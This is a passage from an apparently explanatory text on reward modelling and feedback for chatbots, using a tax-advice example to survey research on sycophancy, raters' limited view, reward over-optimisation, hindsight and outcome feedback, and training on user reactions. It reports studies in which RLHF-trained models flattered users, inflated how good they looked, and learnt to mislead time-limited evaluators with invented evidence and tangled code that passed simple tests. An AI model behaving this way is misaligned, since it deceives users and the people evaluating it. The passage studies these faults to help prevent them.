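Those experiments measured reward models, whose faults can also come from the language models they were built from. Evidence about people is more mixed. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested four versions of one language model: one instructed to put accuracy before agreement, one to flatter the user mildly, one to flatter the user strongly, and a baseline with no special instructions. On factual questions where a simulated user kept pushing a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version got 81.9% right, the baseline 59.6% and the strongly flattering version 8.7%.

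Naveed and Fain then assigned each participant to one version. In one study, 200 people discussed policy questions such as a four-day working week, and in the other, 198 people received comments on emails they had written. Participants found the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three. They rated the flattering versions no higher than the baseline, and the quality of the final emails did not differ significantly. The results suggest that people rate an assistant lower when it readily disagrees, and that extra flattery does not raise its ratings. They do not show people rejecting a correct fact, because participants rated whole conversations about opinions and drafts.

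Other studies fit that reading. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated flattering answers 9% higher in quality than non-flattering ones, both in hypothetical cases and in live conversations. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) used five degrees of validation instead of two. Ratings rose from critical answers to neutral or mildly affirming ones, then fell for openly flattering ones. A developer could therefore try writing corrections more warmly before concluding that raters dislike correction. For the illustrator, that might mean acknowledging that the rent rules are confusing before telling her that only a share of the rent counts.

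Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) study how raters' bias towards agreement passes from labels into a model's behaviour in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. They consider questions that contain a false belief and divide the answers into those that agree with it and those that correct it. Only pairs with one answer of each kind can shift the scores of one group relative to the other. Over these pairs, they average the log-odds that raters choose the agreeing answer. If the Bradley-Terry formula fits the raters' choices, a positive average means that agreeing answers get higher scores on average, and light training on those scores will make agreement more common.

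A reward model can score correction higher on average even when raters prefer agreement in most pairs, because their firm rejection of a few blatant cases of agreement can outweigh a mild preference for it elsewhere. Suppose raters choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time in two pairs and 5% of the time in a third. The log-odds are 0.41, 0.41 and −2.94, which average −0.71, so the reward model scores correction higher overall.

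Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour answers that agree with a user's mistake. They added a mistake to each of a set of factual questions, then generated 64 answers that agreed with it and 64 that corrected it. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. The researchers then used best-of-N selection, in which a policy writes N answers and software keeps the one with the highest score. A larger N produced more agreement with the mistake on the questions where agreeing answers had the higher average score, and less on the rest. OpenAI has likewise attributed ChatGPT's shift towards sycophancy in 2025 to giving short-term preference signals too much weight.

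Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting just enough reward from answers that agree with a false belief to keep such answers as common as they were before training. They proved that this is the smallest change that works, but they did not test it, and it needs software that reliably detects both the false belief and the agreement. They also suspect that the problem is worse when the person who asks a question also rates the answers, because she may believe the mistake in her own question. Lambert points out that using a second person as the rater makes longer conversations impractical, since somebody has to choose an answer before the conversation can go on.

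### When raters cannot check everything

A rater may also be unable to see important parts of what the AI did. The tax chatbot might search a legal database before it answers, while the rater sees only the reply. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models RLHF with a rater who forms a belief about what happened from what she can see, then compares options by their expected value under that belief. Standard RLHF software treats her choices as if she had seen everything, so the reward model learns how good the behaviour looks to her.

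Suppose a chatbot has searched for a rule and failed to find it. The rater values an honest "I could not find the rule" at 0, a checked answer at 4 and an unchecked guess at −3. When a reply doesn't mention the search, she thinks it 80% likely that the chatbot checked. She therefore values a guess that doesn't mention the search at 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × (−3) = 2.6 and prefers it to the honest admission, although she would value it at −3 if she knew it was unchecked. She would prefer the admission only if she thought such a reply was less than 43% likely to have been checked.

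Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*, in which the policy looks better than a truly good one because the rater overestimates it more. The definition does not require intent. The opposite fault is *overjustification*, in which the policy gives up real value so that the rater underestimates it less. With a suspicious rater, the chatbot might paste its whole search log into every reply. Lang and colleagues assumed unlimited comparisons and a fixed rule for what the rater sees in each situation. They proved that a policy that is best by the learned scores, but not truly best, must have at least one of the two faults compared with a truly best policy that scores lower. The result also covers DPO, which has no separate reward model.

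Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested something close to this with real people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They used two tasks with known correct answers. In the first, a language model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the second, a model wrote a program, and ten students had ten minutes to judge it and could run their own tests. Evaluators earned more for correct judgements and did not know whether an output came from before or after RLHF.

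Wen and colleagues trained the reading model separately with two reward models, one based on people's evaluations of answers and arguments for this task and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. They had too few human labels for programming, so they simulated a rater by giving a program one point if it passed the two simplest tests. The correlation between this reward and human verdicts was 0.59, almost as high as the 0.63 correlation among the students' verdicts.

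| Training reward | Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, evaluations of this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena comparisons | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, simulated rater | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Overall approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while correctness barely changed. Evaluators used the full three minutes on the reading task for both the earlier and later outputs, and they spent slightly longer on the later outputs in the programming task, so reduced effort does not explain the higher approval. The errors had become harder to catch. The reading model backed wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence. The programming model wrote tangled code that passed the few simple tests a student was likely to try.

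When Wen and colleagues trained on actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often, so the flawed reward is the most likely cause. The models were small and are now old, and evaluators with more time would have caught more errors. But the evaluators' three minutes is more than many users of a comparison website spend, and more than the two minutes the tax chatbot's rater has.

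One response to these results is to correct for what raters believe. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) cites an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand hovered in front of a ball, and people watching a video approved because they thought it had grasped the ball. A developer who knows what the raters believed can credit their approval to grasping instead of hovering.

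The same correction works for the failed search, if the developer knows about the rater's 80% belief. She valued the silent reply at 2.6. Suppose she valued another reply that came with proof of a check at 4. Software can solve 0.8 × 4 + 0.2v = 2.6 and find that a guess is worth v = −3. But if no reply comes with proof, the value of a checked answer is unknown too. A value of 2 for checked answers and 5 for guesses would fit her choices equally well, and a policy trained on those values would learn to guess.

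Lang and colleagues tested this kind of correction in four simulated cases of software installation. Standard training produced the wrong behaviour every time. Training that accounted for the rater's beliefs produced the right behaviour in three cases, though the researchers attributed one of those to luck because the feedback had not determined the values. They also proved that small errors about the rater's beliefs do little harm when the feedback does determine the values.

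Lang and Forré extended the theory to raters who can see everything but lack the skill to judge it, as with the rent question. They suggest using large AI models to approximate what raters believe, but report no experiment. A developer could begin more simply by asking raters whether they think the chosen answer is legally correct. If the rater who chose A says yes, the developer learns that she wants a definite and correct answer, but he still needs a tax adviser to tell him which answer is correct.

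### When the score rises and the answers get worse

Even with careful, well-informed raters, a reward model will make some mistakes, and training pushes the policy towards high scores whether or not they are deserved. Suppose that, before training, one in a thousand of the chatbot's replies repeats "fully deductible" in every sentence, and that the reward model wrongly scores this reply six points above all others. How often the trained chatbot writes it depends heavily on the penalty β. Under the formula for the best policy, the rate is 2% when β is 2, 29% when β is 1, and 99% when β is 0.5.

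Training may stop well before that end point. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) proved for a simplified policy that wrong scores for sufficiently improbable answers hardly affect a training run of limited length, because each answer's influence on the update depends on how often the policy writes it. The danger therefore grows with the length of training and with how often the policy already writes answers that the reward model overrates.

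Over-optimisation does not show in the reward curve. *R-Align* (2026) trained two copies of the same policy, each with a different language model as judge. The two judges had similar results on reward-model benchmarks. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but regular tests on general, scientific, coding and instruction-following tasks showed that one policy improved while the other collapsed.

Changes in style can give an earlier warning. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) compared reward models with between 7 billion and 72 billion weights. The policy tended to raise its score by writing longer answers when trained with the smallest reward model, but answer length stayed much more stable with the largest. A developer can track length, list formatting and stock phrases throughout training with almost no extra work, and read samples when one of them drifts.

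To find the cause, he also needs new ratings of the current outputs and a check of correctness that depends on neither the reward model nor ordinary raters.

| Reward model's score | New ratings from people | Independent check | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rise | Improves | Training is working |
| Rises | Fall | Worsens | The policy exploits the reward model's errors |
| Rises | Rise | Flat or worse | The policy exploits the raters' weaknesses |

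Wen and colleagues' models fit the last row, and developers who read a few outputs could be fooled in the same way as the evaluators. A detector that read the model's internal activity didn't help either. It worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but did little better than chance on code from their RLHF model. For the tax chatbot, the independent check would come from an adviser who can consult the law and has no time limit. Earlier copies of the policy are worth keeping, so that the developer can return to the last one that passed.

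### What held-out accuracy predicts

Before using the reward model, the developer can test it on pairs of answers held out from fitting. Its accuracy is the share of pairs in which it gives the higher score to the answer the rater chose. Raters' mistakes limit that figure. If each rater finds the better answer 84% of the time, a perfect reward model will match only 84% of the labels. Accuracy also rises when the reward model shares the raters' bias toward a confident tone.

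Public benchmarks avoid some of this by using answers whose quality is easier to establish. RewardBench 2 has 1,865 questions on factual accuracy, following exact instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and cases with several equally good answers. For most of them, the reward model must pick the one good answer out of four, so guessing scores 25%. The best reward model Malik and colleagues tested averaged 84.1% overall but scored only 66.3% on following exact instructions.

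Accuracy on RewardBench 2 predicts how well a reward model chooses among answers better than it predicts how well the model works for reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 answers to questions from seven other tests, and the quality of the picks had a correlation of 0.87 with accuracy on RewardBench 2. They also used 17 reward models for reinforcement learning with PPO, a standard algorithm. Very poor reward models produced poor policies, but any score between 49.8 and 68.5 led to about the same result. Some of the top scorers failed to improve the policy at all because they had started from a different family of language models than the policy had.

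Other recent results also show a weak link between benchmark rankings and downstream performance. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models can follow individual users' preferences. Its ranking of reward models had a correlation of 0.26 with their ranking in best-of-N selection and 0.37 with their ranking after PPO. For two older benchmarks, the correlations were 0.14 or below. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) had already found that, among the leading reward models, those with higher scores on the original RewardBench tended to give worse results after training.

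Part of the explanation, according to Shang and colleagues, is that accuracy counts every wrong ranking as equally harmful. In the simplest version of their analysis, the push an answer receives in training is its current probability multiplied by how far its reward exceeds the policy's average. Suppose the chatbot writes the wrong answer A 50% of the time, a bland "ask an accountant" 45% of the time, and the good answer B 5% of the time. Their true rewards are 0, 0.5 and 1, so the average is 0.275. The bland answer gets a push of 0.45 × 0.225 = 0.101, while B gets only 0.05 × 0.725 = 0.036, so training at first favours the bland answer because it is already common.

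If the reward model instead wrongly gives the bland answer 0, the average drops to 0.05, the push on the bland answer becomes slightly negative, and B's push rises to 0.048. This mistake lowers the reward model's accuracy but helps the policy. Shang and colleagues built accuracy measures that give less weight to harmless errors and tested them with three families of language models. The new measures usually predicted the trained policy's performance better than plain accuracy did, but the correlation was still sometimes weak.

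Malik and colleagues advise developers to copy the training recipe behind a high-scoring reward model, instead of downloading the model, and to apply it to a model from the same family as their policy. For the tax chatbot, the developer could use held-out accuracy to discard the worst candidate reward models, then run a short round of policy training with each of the remaining two or three. The adviser could then mark answers from each policy without knowing which policy wrote them.

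## Collecting reports of what happened afterwards

A tax adviser can tell the developer whether a chatbot's answer states the law correctly, but not whether the illustrator who asked the question understood the answer, what she entered on her tax return, or how the tax office responded. The illustrator can report these things, but only months later, so the developer needs a reason to prefer her later account to the rating she could give immediately.

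### The forecast inside an immediate rating

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, offer such a reason. Their argument has five steps:

1. The worth of advice depends on what happens when somebody acts on it.
2. When a person rates advice immediately, nothing has happened yet, so her rating rests on a forecast.
3. Her forecast depends on what she believes about the facts, and the advice has just changed those beliefs.
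4. Training rewards whatever raises the rating. An answer can raise it by leading to a better result or merely by making her expect one, and raising expectations is often easier.
5. Once she has seen the result, she no longer needs a forecast. The answer can still affect her rating by changing what she did, but that is the kind of influence the developer wants.

In symbols, let z be the user's state of mind after the conversation, and let U(s, z) be how well things turn out for her if the facts are s. The immediate and hindsight values are then

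$$V_{\text{immediate}}=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim b(\cdot\mid z)}\big[U(s,z)\big],\qquad V_{\text{hindsight}}=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim P}\big[U(s,z)\big]$$

Both values depend on z, because what she believes determines what she does. In the immediate value, z also determines b, her beliefs about the facts, so a misleading answer can raise the value without improving anything. The hindsight value takes the facts from P, which the answer cannot change.

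Suppose the illustrator values an accepted claim for the whole rent at 10, an accepted claim for the work room's share at 3, and a rejection at −5. Answer A leaves her 90% sure that the office will accept the whole rent, so it seems to be worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−5) = 8.5. Answer B seems to be worth 3. If the office rejects 60% of claims for the whole rent, people who follow A get 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × (−5) = 1 on average, while people who follow B still get 3. Collecting ratings after the office decides, instead of immediately, would therefore change the preferred answer from A to B.

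If officials rejected fewer than 47% of claims for the whole rent, A would win in hindsight too, since enough users would get away with it.

Here the rater may know exactly what the chatbot did and still misjudge what will follow. This differs from the problem in Lang and colleagues' theory, where she misjudges what the chatbot has already done.

### Training on simulated results

Real consequences take time to appear, and some of them hurt people, so Liang and colleagues simulated them. In their main task, a chatbot advised a shopper on three products, such as televisions. Only the chatbot could see the products' features. A larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the shopper, who had one firm requirement, such as 8K resolution. The shopper consulted the chatbots of two shops, decided what to buy and picked the shop with the better service.

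For standard training, the simulated shopper chose between the shops right after the conversations, while for hindsight training the software first showed it whether the purchase met the requirement. AI raters supplied all the training labels, 10,000 comparisons for each task, and the outcomes were simulated.

Liang and colleagues also scored the true result of each purchase. A product that lacked the required feature scored −1, and buying nothing scored 0. A suitable product scored the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. For example, a shopper who paid $1,860 for a television when the cheapest suitable one cost $1,438 scored 0.77.

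With one small model, standard training raised the simulated shopper's average satisfaction to 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while the true result fell to −0.71. With hindsight training, satisfaction reached only 0.41, but the true result was 0.18. The simulator did not have to be very good, since the true result still reached 0.12 when the small model simulated the outcomes itself.

Liang and colleagues then tested two trained chatbots on 200 people, assigning half to each. Participants received a requirement, questioned the chatbot and decided whether to buy. They rated the service, and buyers then learnt whether the product met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product. The study used this choice to measure regret.

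| Measure | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the result, 1 to 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the result, 1 to 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True result, at most 1 | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret | 64% | 23% |

A developer who saw only the first row would have had no reason to prefer the better chatbot. The study is good evidence that people change their minds when they learn that advice was wrong. It is weaker evidence about outcome reports, because participants took only about five minutes and spent none of their own money. Every buyer also learnt the truth immediately, so they had nothing to remember, and nothing else could have caused the result. The 200 participants saw only ten different shopping situations in total.

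A small test compared the AI raters with people. In ten situations, 30 people each chose the better of two shops, and the AI rater agreed with the majority every time. Ten situations are too few to be conclusive, since a rater that agreed with the majority only 80% of the time would still match it in all ten about one time in nine.

One of the hindsight-trained chatbots misled a shopper in a way the method didn't catch. The shopper wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, one at $950 and one at $770, but the chatbot said only the $950 model did. The shopper bought it, and the simulated result confirmed that the racks were adjustable. Liang and colleagues blame the limited information in the simulation, which revealed nothing about the products the shopper had turned down. Reports from real customers also lack information about the products they didn't buy.

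Training on simulated results can also lead the policy to exploit the simulator's errors. Gupta (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Downstream Feedback*, proves that a reward based on simulated results ranks answers correctly if the simulator's grades match users' real welfare on average. When the simulator is a learned model, nothing guarantees that match, and training may find answers whose results the simulator overestimates. This is less of a risk with automatically checked rewards, such as software tests.

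### What people revise after two days

In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected later judgements about ordinary chatbot use. They built a browser extension that recognised conversations on nine topics, including shopping, travel, job applications and homework, and asked the user to rate the answer. The extension then checked the user's Gmail account for a message, such as a booking confirmation, that was on the same topic and shared enough words with the conversation. When one arrived, it showed the user the original question and answer and asked for a new rating.

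Eight people used the extension for two weeks. It captured 182 conversations, of which 71 received both ratings, on average 44 hours apart. Participants lowered their trust ratings 32 times and raised them 8 times. They lowered their accuracy ratings 20 times and raised them 3 times, and lowered their relevance ratings 36 times and raised them 18 times.

Participants gave some reasons in interviews. One had relied on ChatGPT's description of a workplace policy and confidently emailed it to colleagues, one of whom then explained that the policy no longer existed. Another cooked a generated recipe, needed YouTube to get through it and was disappointed with the meal, although that conversation was not one of those rated. Opinions sometimes improved too. One participant asked about a school project, then read several papers and raised his ratings for relevance and accuracy.

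There is too little data to estimate how often people change their minds. The fall in trust was the only change that met the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.045). Gebreegziabher and colleagues tested five qualities, and five independent tests would produce at least one such result by chance about 23% of the time. All 29 revisions of clarity were downward, but p was 0.068, which suggests that the test accounted for how few people made them. Homework made up 69% of the conversations, so the results provide little evidence about purchases or careers.

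It is also unclear what the participants were reacting to. An email about a trip does not prove that the user followed the chatbot's advice, and people may judge an answer more strictly on a second look even if nothing has happened in the meantime. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked to a chatbot about relationships on five consecutive days. Changes in how competent, useful and close the chatbot seemed came more from repeated use than from whether it knew anything about them. A developer can check for such changes by asking some users to rate an answer again before they could have seen any result.

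### Impressions against measured results

People can misjudge even results they experienced themselves. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) asked 16 programmers to work on 246 real tasks in software projects they knew well, and randomly chose for each task whether AI tools were allowed. The programmers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%. Afterwards, they believed it had saved them 20%, but tasks actually took 19% longer with AI.

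The programmers were good observers in other respects. Their estimates of how long individual tasks would take had correlations of about 0.6 with the actual times, and they logged their hours reliably. On tasks with a screen recording, the logs gave a slowdown of 24% and the recordings gave 25%. Estimating the effect of AI is harder because it requires a comparison with the same task done without AI, which nobody had seen. The slowdown figure is out of date because the tools are from early 2025, but "How long did this task take?" is still a better question for an outcome report than "How much time did the AI save you?"

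METR (2026), the research organisation that ran the trial, gives a similar warning about its survey of AI use. It considers surveys cheap and useful but finds that people struggle to answer complex quantitative questions accurately.

A study by the UK government's AI Security Institute, *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), found a different gap between impressions and results. In the study, 2,302 people talked with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice, as did 60% of the hobby group, who had also received suggestions.

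People who said they had followed the advice also gave it higher ratings for making them feel better, by about one point on a five-point scale. The difference was just as large in the hobby group, and questionnaires on mood, sleep, anxiety and similar matters found no lasting advantage for personal advice. Without these comparisons, a developer would conclude from the ratings that the personal advice worked. Luettgau and colleagues suggest that people who tend to report following advice may also tend to report feeling better, perhaps because they think the researchers expect it.

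The advice in the trial may still have helped. Both groups talked to a chatbot, so the comparison would not show a benefit they shared, and one short conversation is a weak treatment. *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, a six-week randomised trial from 2026, found gains in well-being from an app designed for that purpose. Results also depend on when people are asked. In *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (2025), people felt happier right after talking to a chatbot than after writing a journal entry on the same topic. In the AI Security Institute's trial, the differences in well-being right after the conversation had disappeared by the follow-up.

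### Writing the report

An outcome report should therefore consist mainly of facts about one use, and the developer should keep the user's opinions separate. To choose which uses to follow up, he should first look for answers that the user is likely to act on and whose results she can observe within a reasonable time. The rent question qualifies, but a request for a birthday poem doesn't. He should then draw uses at random from these candidates before he knows how they turned out. If he waits for users to write in, he will mostly hear from those with a strong reason to write.

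The next decision is when to ask. Luettgau and colleagues asked after a fixed delay, while Gebreegziabher and colleagues waited for an event. For a tax return, two short requests work better than one long one. The first is sent just after the filing deadline, when the illustrator can still say what she entered, and the second after the tax office has decided, when she can report the outcome.

Some consequences continue long after any sensible date for a report. Liang and colleagues bound how much a cut-off can miss. If each month's consequences count 10% less than the previous month's, a report after three months misses up to 0.9⁴ = 66% of the total possible weight, and a report after a year misses up to 25%. These are worst cases. One decision by the tax office settles most of what matters about the rent, but for advice on changing careers, three months may be far too soon.

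Here is a complete report for the illustrator:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Use | Answer A to a question about deducting rent, given on 4 March by version 12 of the chatbot |
| Selection | Random draw, one in 50 questions about rent |
| Rating on the day | 5 out of 5 |
| Action, recorded on 2 April | Claimed the whole year's rent, €12,000, in the box the chatbot had named; took no other advice |
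| Result, recorded on 5 June | The tax office rejected the return |
| Reason in the letter | Most of the rent pays for living space |
| Evidence | Photo of the relevant page, with name and tax number blacked out |
| Rating after the result | 1 out of 5 |
| Label | Rent advice: wrong. Rest of the answer: no label |

The line about other advice helps separate the chatbot's effect from other causes, but doing so also takes further methods. The two ratings may be useful for studying users, but they should not decide the label. Someone might follow answer B, have her claim rejected because she also kept a guest bed in the work room, and give the answer one star, even though it had told her that the deduction depended on how she used the room.

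To turn reports into labels, the developer should write the rules before he reads any:

- If the office rejects the claim because of the rent advice, the label is 0.
- If the office examines the rent and accepts the claim, the label is 1.
- If the office accepts the return without any sign that it checked the rent, the label lies between 0 and 1.
- If the user did not follow the answer, or the office objected to something else, the report gives no label for correctness.
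- If she does not reply, the label is missing. Counting silence as success would reward answers whose victims give up on the chatbot.

Unchecked acceptances will probably be common, and their value depends on how often officials catch mistakes. Suppose the developer initially gives the rent advice a 50% chance of being right, and the office accepts every correct claim. If the office catches 60% of wrong claims, an acceptance raises that chance to 1/(1 + 0.4) = 71%. If it catches only 20%, the chance rises to 1/(1 + 0.8) = 56%, hardly above the original 50%. A reward model that predicts a probability can learn from a target of 0.56 just as it can from 0 or 1.

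Each of these labels applies to a single answer, so they can't be used directly in methods such as DPO that need a chosen and a rejected answer. The developer could pair different answers given to two users who asked about rent. But one user might have a simpler tax situation, and the comparison would then reflect differences between the users as much as differences between the answers.

### Silence, poor memory and false reports

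Most users have little reason to answer. Suppose 1,000 people follow answer A and the office rejects 600 of their returns. If 30% of the people with a rejection report it, but only 10% of those with an acceptance do, the developer receives 180 reports of rejection and 40 of acceptance, and would estimate the rejection rate at 82% instead of 60%. Collecting more reports in the same way would only make the developer more confident in the wrong figure.

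METR (2026) had a similar problem when it repeated its programming trial with newer tools. The second trial covered 57 programmers and over 800 tasks. With AI, tasks took 18% less time among programmers from the first trial and 4% less among new recruits, though both estimates were compatible with no effect. Some programmers had declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks for the same reason. One avoided tasks that he thought would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. METR concluded that its data probably understated the speed-up and began to redesign the study.

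Money and reminders help bring participants back. Luettgau and colleagues raised the pay from £12 to £18 an hour for the second session, and about 95% of participants returned. Akbulut and colleagues sent three reminders for each daily session and paid a $4 bonus to people who finished all five. However, these participants had signed up for paid research, and METR's trial, which had cut its rate from $150 to $50 an hour, suggests that lower pay makes selection bias worse.

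A developer with a limited budget can spend it on contacting a random sample of the users who did not report. In the example, there were 780 such users, and the office had rejected 420 of them. If the developer phones 100 of the 780 and all of them answer, he should hear of about 54 rejections. He can then estimate the rejection rate among all users as 0.22 × 82% + 0.78 × 54% = 60%. The calls remove the bias only if nearly everyone he phones agrees to talk.

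Helping users remember is easier. Gebreegziabher and colleagues' extension displayed the original exchange and, if the user agreed, used her browsing history from the days in between. Participants said the history helped them reconstruct their reasoning. Because using this history reduces privacy, the extension kept it on the user's own computer and asked for permission each time, covering only the period between the conversation and the email. Three of the eight participants still wanted finer control, such as approving individual web addresses. For the tax chatbot, a stored copy of the answer and an early note of what the user entered would provide most of the help users need to remember, without any browsing history.

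Asking users for reports can also change the behaviour being recorded. One participant became more sceptical of flattering answers after repeated surveys. The developer could therefore send a random group of users only the final request and compare their reports with the others'.

Many outcomes go unreported because the person who would have to report them never learns of them. A user whose incorrect tax claim is accepted does not know that it was wrong, and the buyer of the $950 dishwasher does not know about the cheaper one. The developer could pay the tax adviser to check a random sample of accepted claims, which would reveal errors that officials missed. Simulation can estimate what would have happened after the other answer, to the extent that the simulator is reliable.

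Other effects build up over many conversations, so a report about a single answer cannot capture them. To measure one such effect, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) randomly assigned 625 people to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day, then compared the two groups' loneliness and social lives. This method can detect a harm that users never connect with the chatbot, but it cannot identify which answers caused the harm.

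Finally, some reports are false. A user may want to please the developer, collect the payment without reading the questions, or sincerely believe that bad advice helped. Gupta calculates how many such users it takes to reverse a ranking. Suppose answer B leads to a good result for a share W_B of users and answer A for a smaller share W_A, and suppose a fraction ε of users would report an average result of G after answer A, whatever really happened. If reports about B are honest, A looks better once

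$$\varepsilon>\frac{W_B-W_A}{G-W_A}$$

If answer B works for 70% of its users and answer A for 40%, more than half of A's users would have to report success regardless of what happened before A looked better than B. If A works for 68%, just over 6% are enough. Outcome reports are therefore fairly reliable for detecting bad answers, but a small share of false reports can reverse the order of two good answers with similar success rates.

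One remedy is to drop the most extreme reports before averaging. Suppose ten users of each answer report how much of their claim the office allowed. All users of B report 60%. Nine users of A report 57%, and one falsely reports 100%, which raises A's average to 61.3%, higher than B's. Dropping the highest and lowest report for each answer lowers A's average to 57% and leaves B's at 60%. Gupta proves that trimming keeps the answers in the right order if the share of false reports is smaller than the share dropped at each end and the answers differ by enough. However, the trimmed average no longer estimates the true result, and dropping 10% of reports at each end can shift the average by up to 20 percentage points.

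Trimming does not help with reports that contain only "accepted" or "rejected". If the developer drops the same number of acceptances and rejections from each of two equally large sets of reports, the answer with more acceptances still has more. He needs evidence for these reports. Asking everyone for the letter would discourage many people from reporting, but asking a random tenth would let him estimate how many reports are false. He should also pay the same for reports of rejection as for reports of acceptance.

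False reports would do far more damage if a policy learned which users will praise anything. It could give those users answer A and everyone else answer B, so that all the reports about A came from people who always claim success. Gupta's simulated version avoids this by testing every answer on a fresh random sample of users. Real reports come only from people who received the answer, so the developer would have to randomly choose which users get which answer, at least in the conversations used for training.

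## Using reactions and behaviour from deployed products

Outcome reports depend on users answering questions, and most users won't. Developers can still learn from how those users behave. After reading answer A, the illustrator might press the thumbs-up button, copy the text, write "are you sure?" or close the window. Each of these is a *behavioural trace*, something a user does that developers read as feedback. Traces are cheap to collect and come from people with real questions. But users act for their own reasons, which developers have to guess.

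### From a click to a label

The simplest label records whether something happened. Software marks an answer 1 if the user gave it a thumbs-up and 0 if she didn't, then fits a reward model that predicts the probability u of a 1. For an answer with label s, fitting lowers the loss

$$-\big[s\log u+(1-s)\log(1-u)\big]$$

When few users give a thumbs-up, marking every other answer 0 provides almost no information about quality. Suppose users are pleased with half of all answers, and they give a thumbs-up to one in 500 of those and to no others. Then 0.1% of answers get a 1, and 49.95% of the answers marked 0 also pleased their users. The reward model has to learn from whatever sets the rare 1s apart, which may be quality or something else that makes people press the button.

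A follow-up message has to be interpreted before it can be used as a label. Usually a language model classifies it as thanks, a correction, a repeated request and so on. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) studied these messages in two large collections of chatbot conversations. Compared with training only on whether the user was satisfied, also using what the user wanted, such as a clarification, improved results on short questions written for a benchmark but not on longer, more complex ones.

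Other traces have their own usual readings, and each leaves some people out.

| Trace | Usual reading | Another possible reason | Who leaves no trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up or heart | Good answer | A friendly goodbye; belief in a wrong answer | Most people, who read the answer and move on |
| Thumbs-down | Bad answer | An unwelcome fact; a justified refusal | People who gave up without comment |
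| Follow-up message | Thanks mean success, complaints mean failure | Politeness; a new idea | People who left after one answer |
| Edit | The changed part was wrong | Taste; a change of plan | People who missed the error or edited in another program |
| Retry | The first answer failed | Curiosity about alternatives | People who gave up instead |
| Coming back another day | The product is useful | Habit; an employer's choice | People whose problem is solved for good |
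| Purchase | The recommendation suited the buyer | Price; advertising | People who bought elsewhere |
| Return of the goods | The recommendation was bad | A change of mind | People who kept a bad product to avoid the trouble |

Collecting more traces does not add the people who are missing from the data. Suppose 90% of a chatbot's answers concern facts, and one in 10,000 of these gets a heart. The other 10% are in friendly chats, where one in 100 answers gets a heart. About 0.1% of all answers then get a heart, and 92% of the hearts come from friendly chats. A reward model fitted to these hearts mostly learns what people like in a friendly chat.

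The mix of people who send feedback can also change over time. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for conversations that might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. These became more common between late 2024 and late 2025 among conversations on which users of Anthropic's Claude.ai had sent feedback. The researchers could not tell whether the conversations had changed or different people had begun sending feedback.

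### Training a chatbot on hearts

Meta tried training its Meta AI chatbot on "love" reactions, the hearts users can leave by pressing and holding an answer. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) wanted a signal that was common enough to train on, clearly positive or negative, and related to long-term satisfaction. They checked how hearts, thumbs-up and thumbs-down each related to whether new users were still active in their second week. Hearts had the strongest positive association with staying active, and thumbs-down had a negative one. However, people who already like a chatbot may both leave hearts and come back, so the association does not show that earning more hearts would keep more users.

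Only about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages received a heart. Han and colleagues built a dataset of a million examples and raised the share with hearts to 10% to give the reward model enough of them to learn from. This multiplies the odds of a heart by about 111, so a predicted probability of 50% corresponds to a real rate of about 0.9%. Training relies on the order of the answers, which stays the same.

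The reward model predicted live results well. Across ten versions of the chatbot that Meta had not trained on heart reactions, the average reward score on 10,000 fixed prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in the rate of heart reactions in live tests.

Han and colleagues then trained three versions of a chatbot based on Llama 3 70B. Each used a helpfulness reward based on annotators' comparisons, with a weight of 0.7, and a safety reward with a weight of 0.3. Only the weight on hearts differed. Meta randomly assigned users to the three versions, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

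| Weight on hearts | Change in heart rate | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

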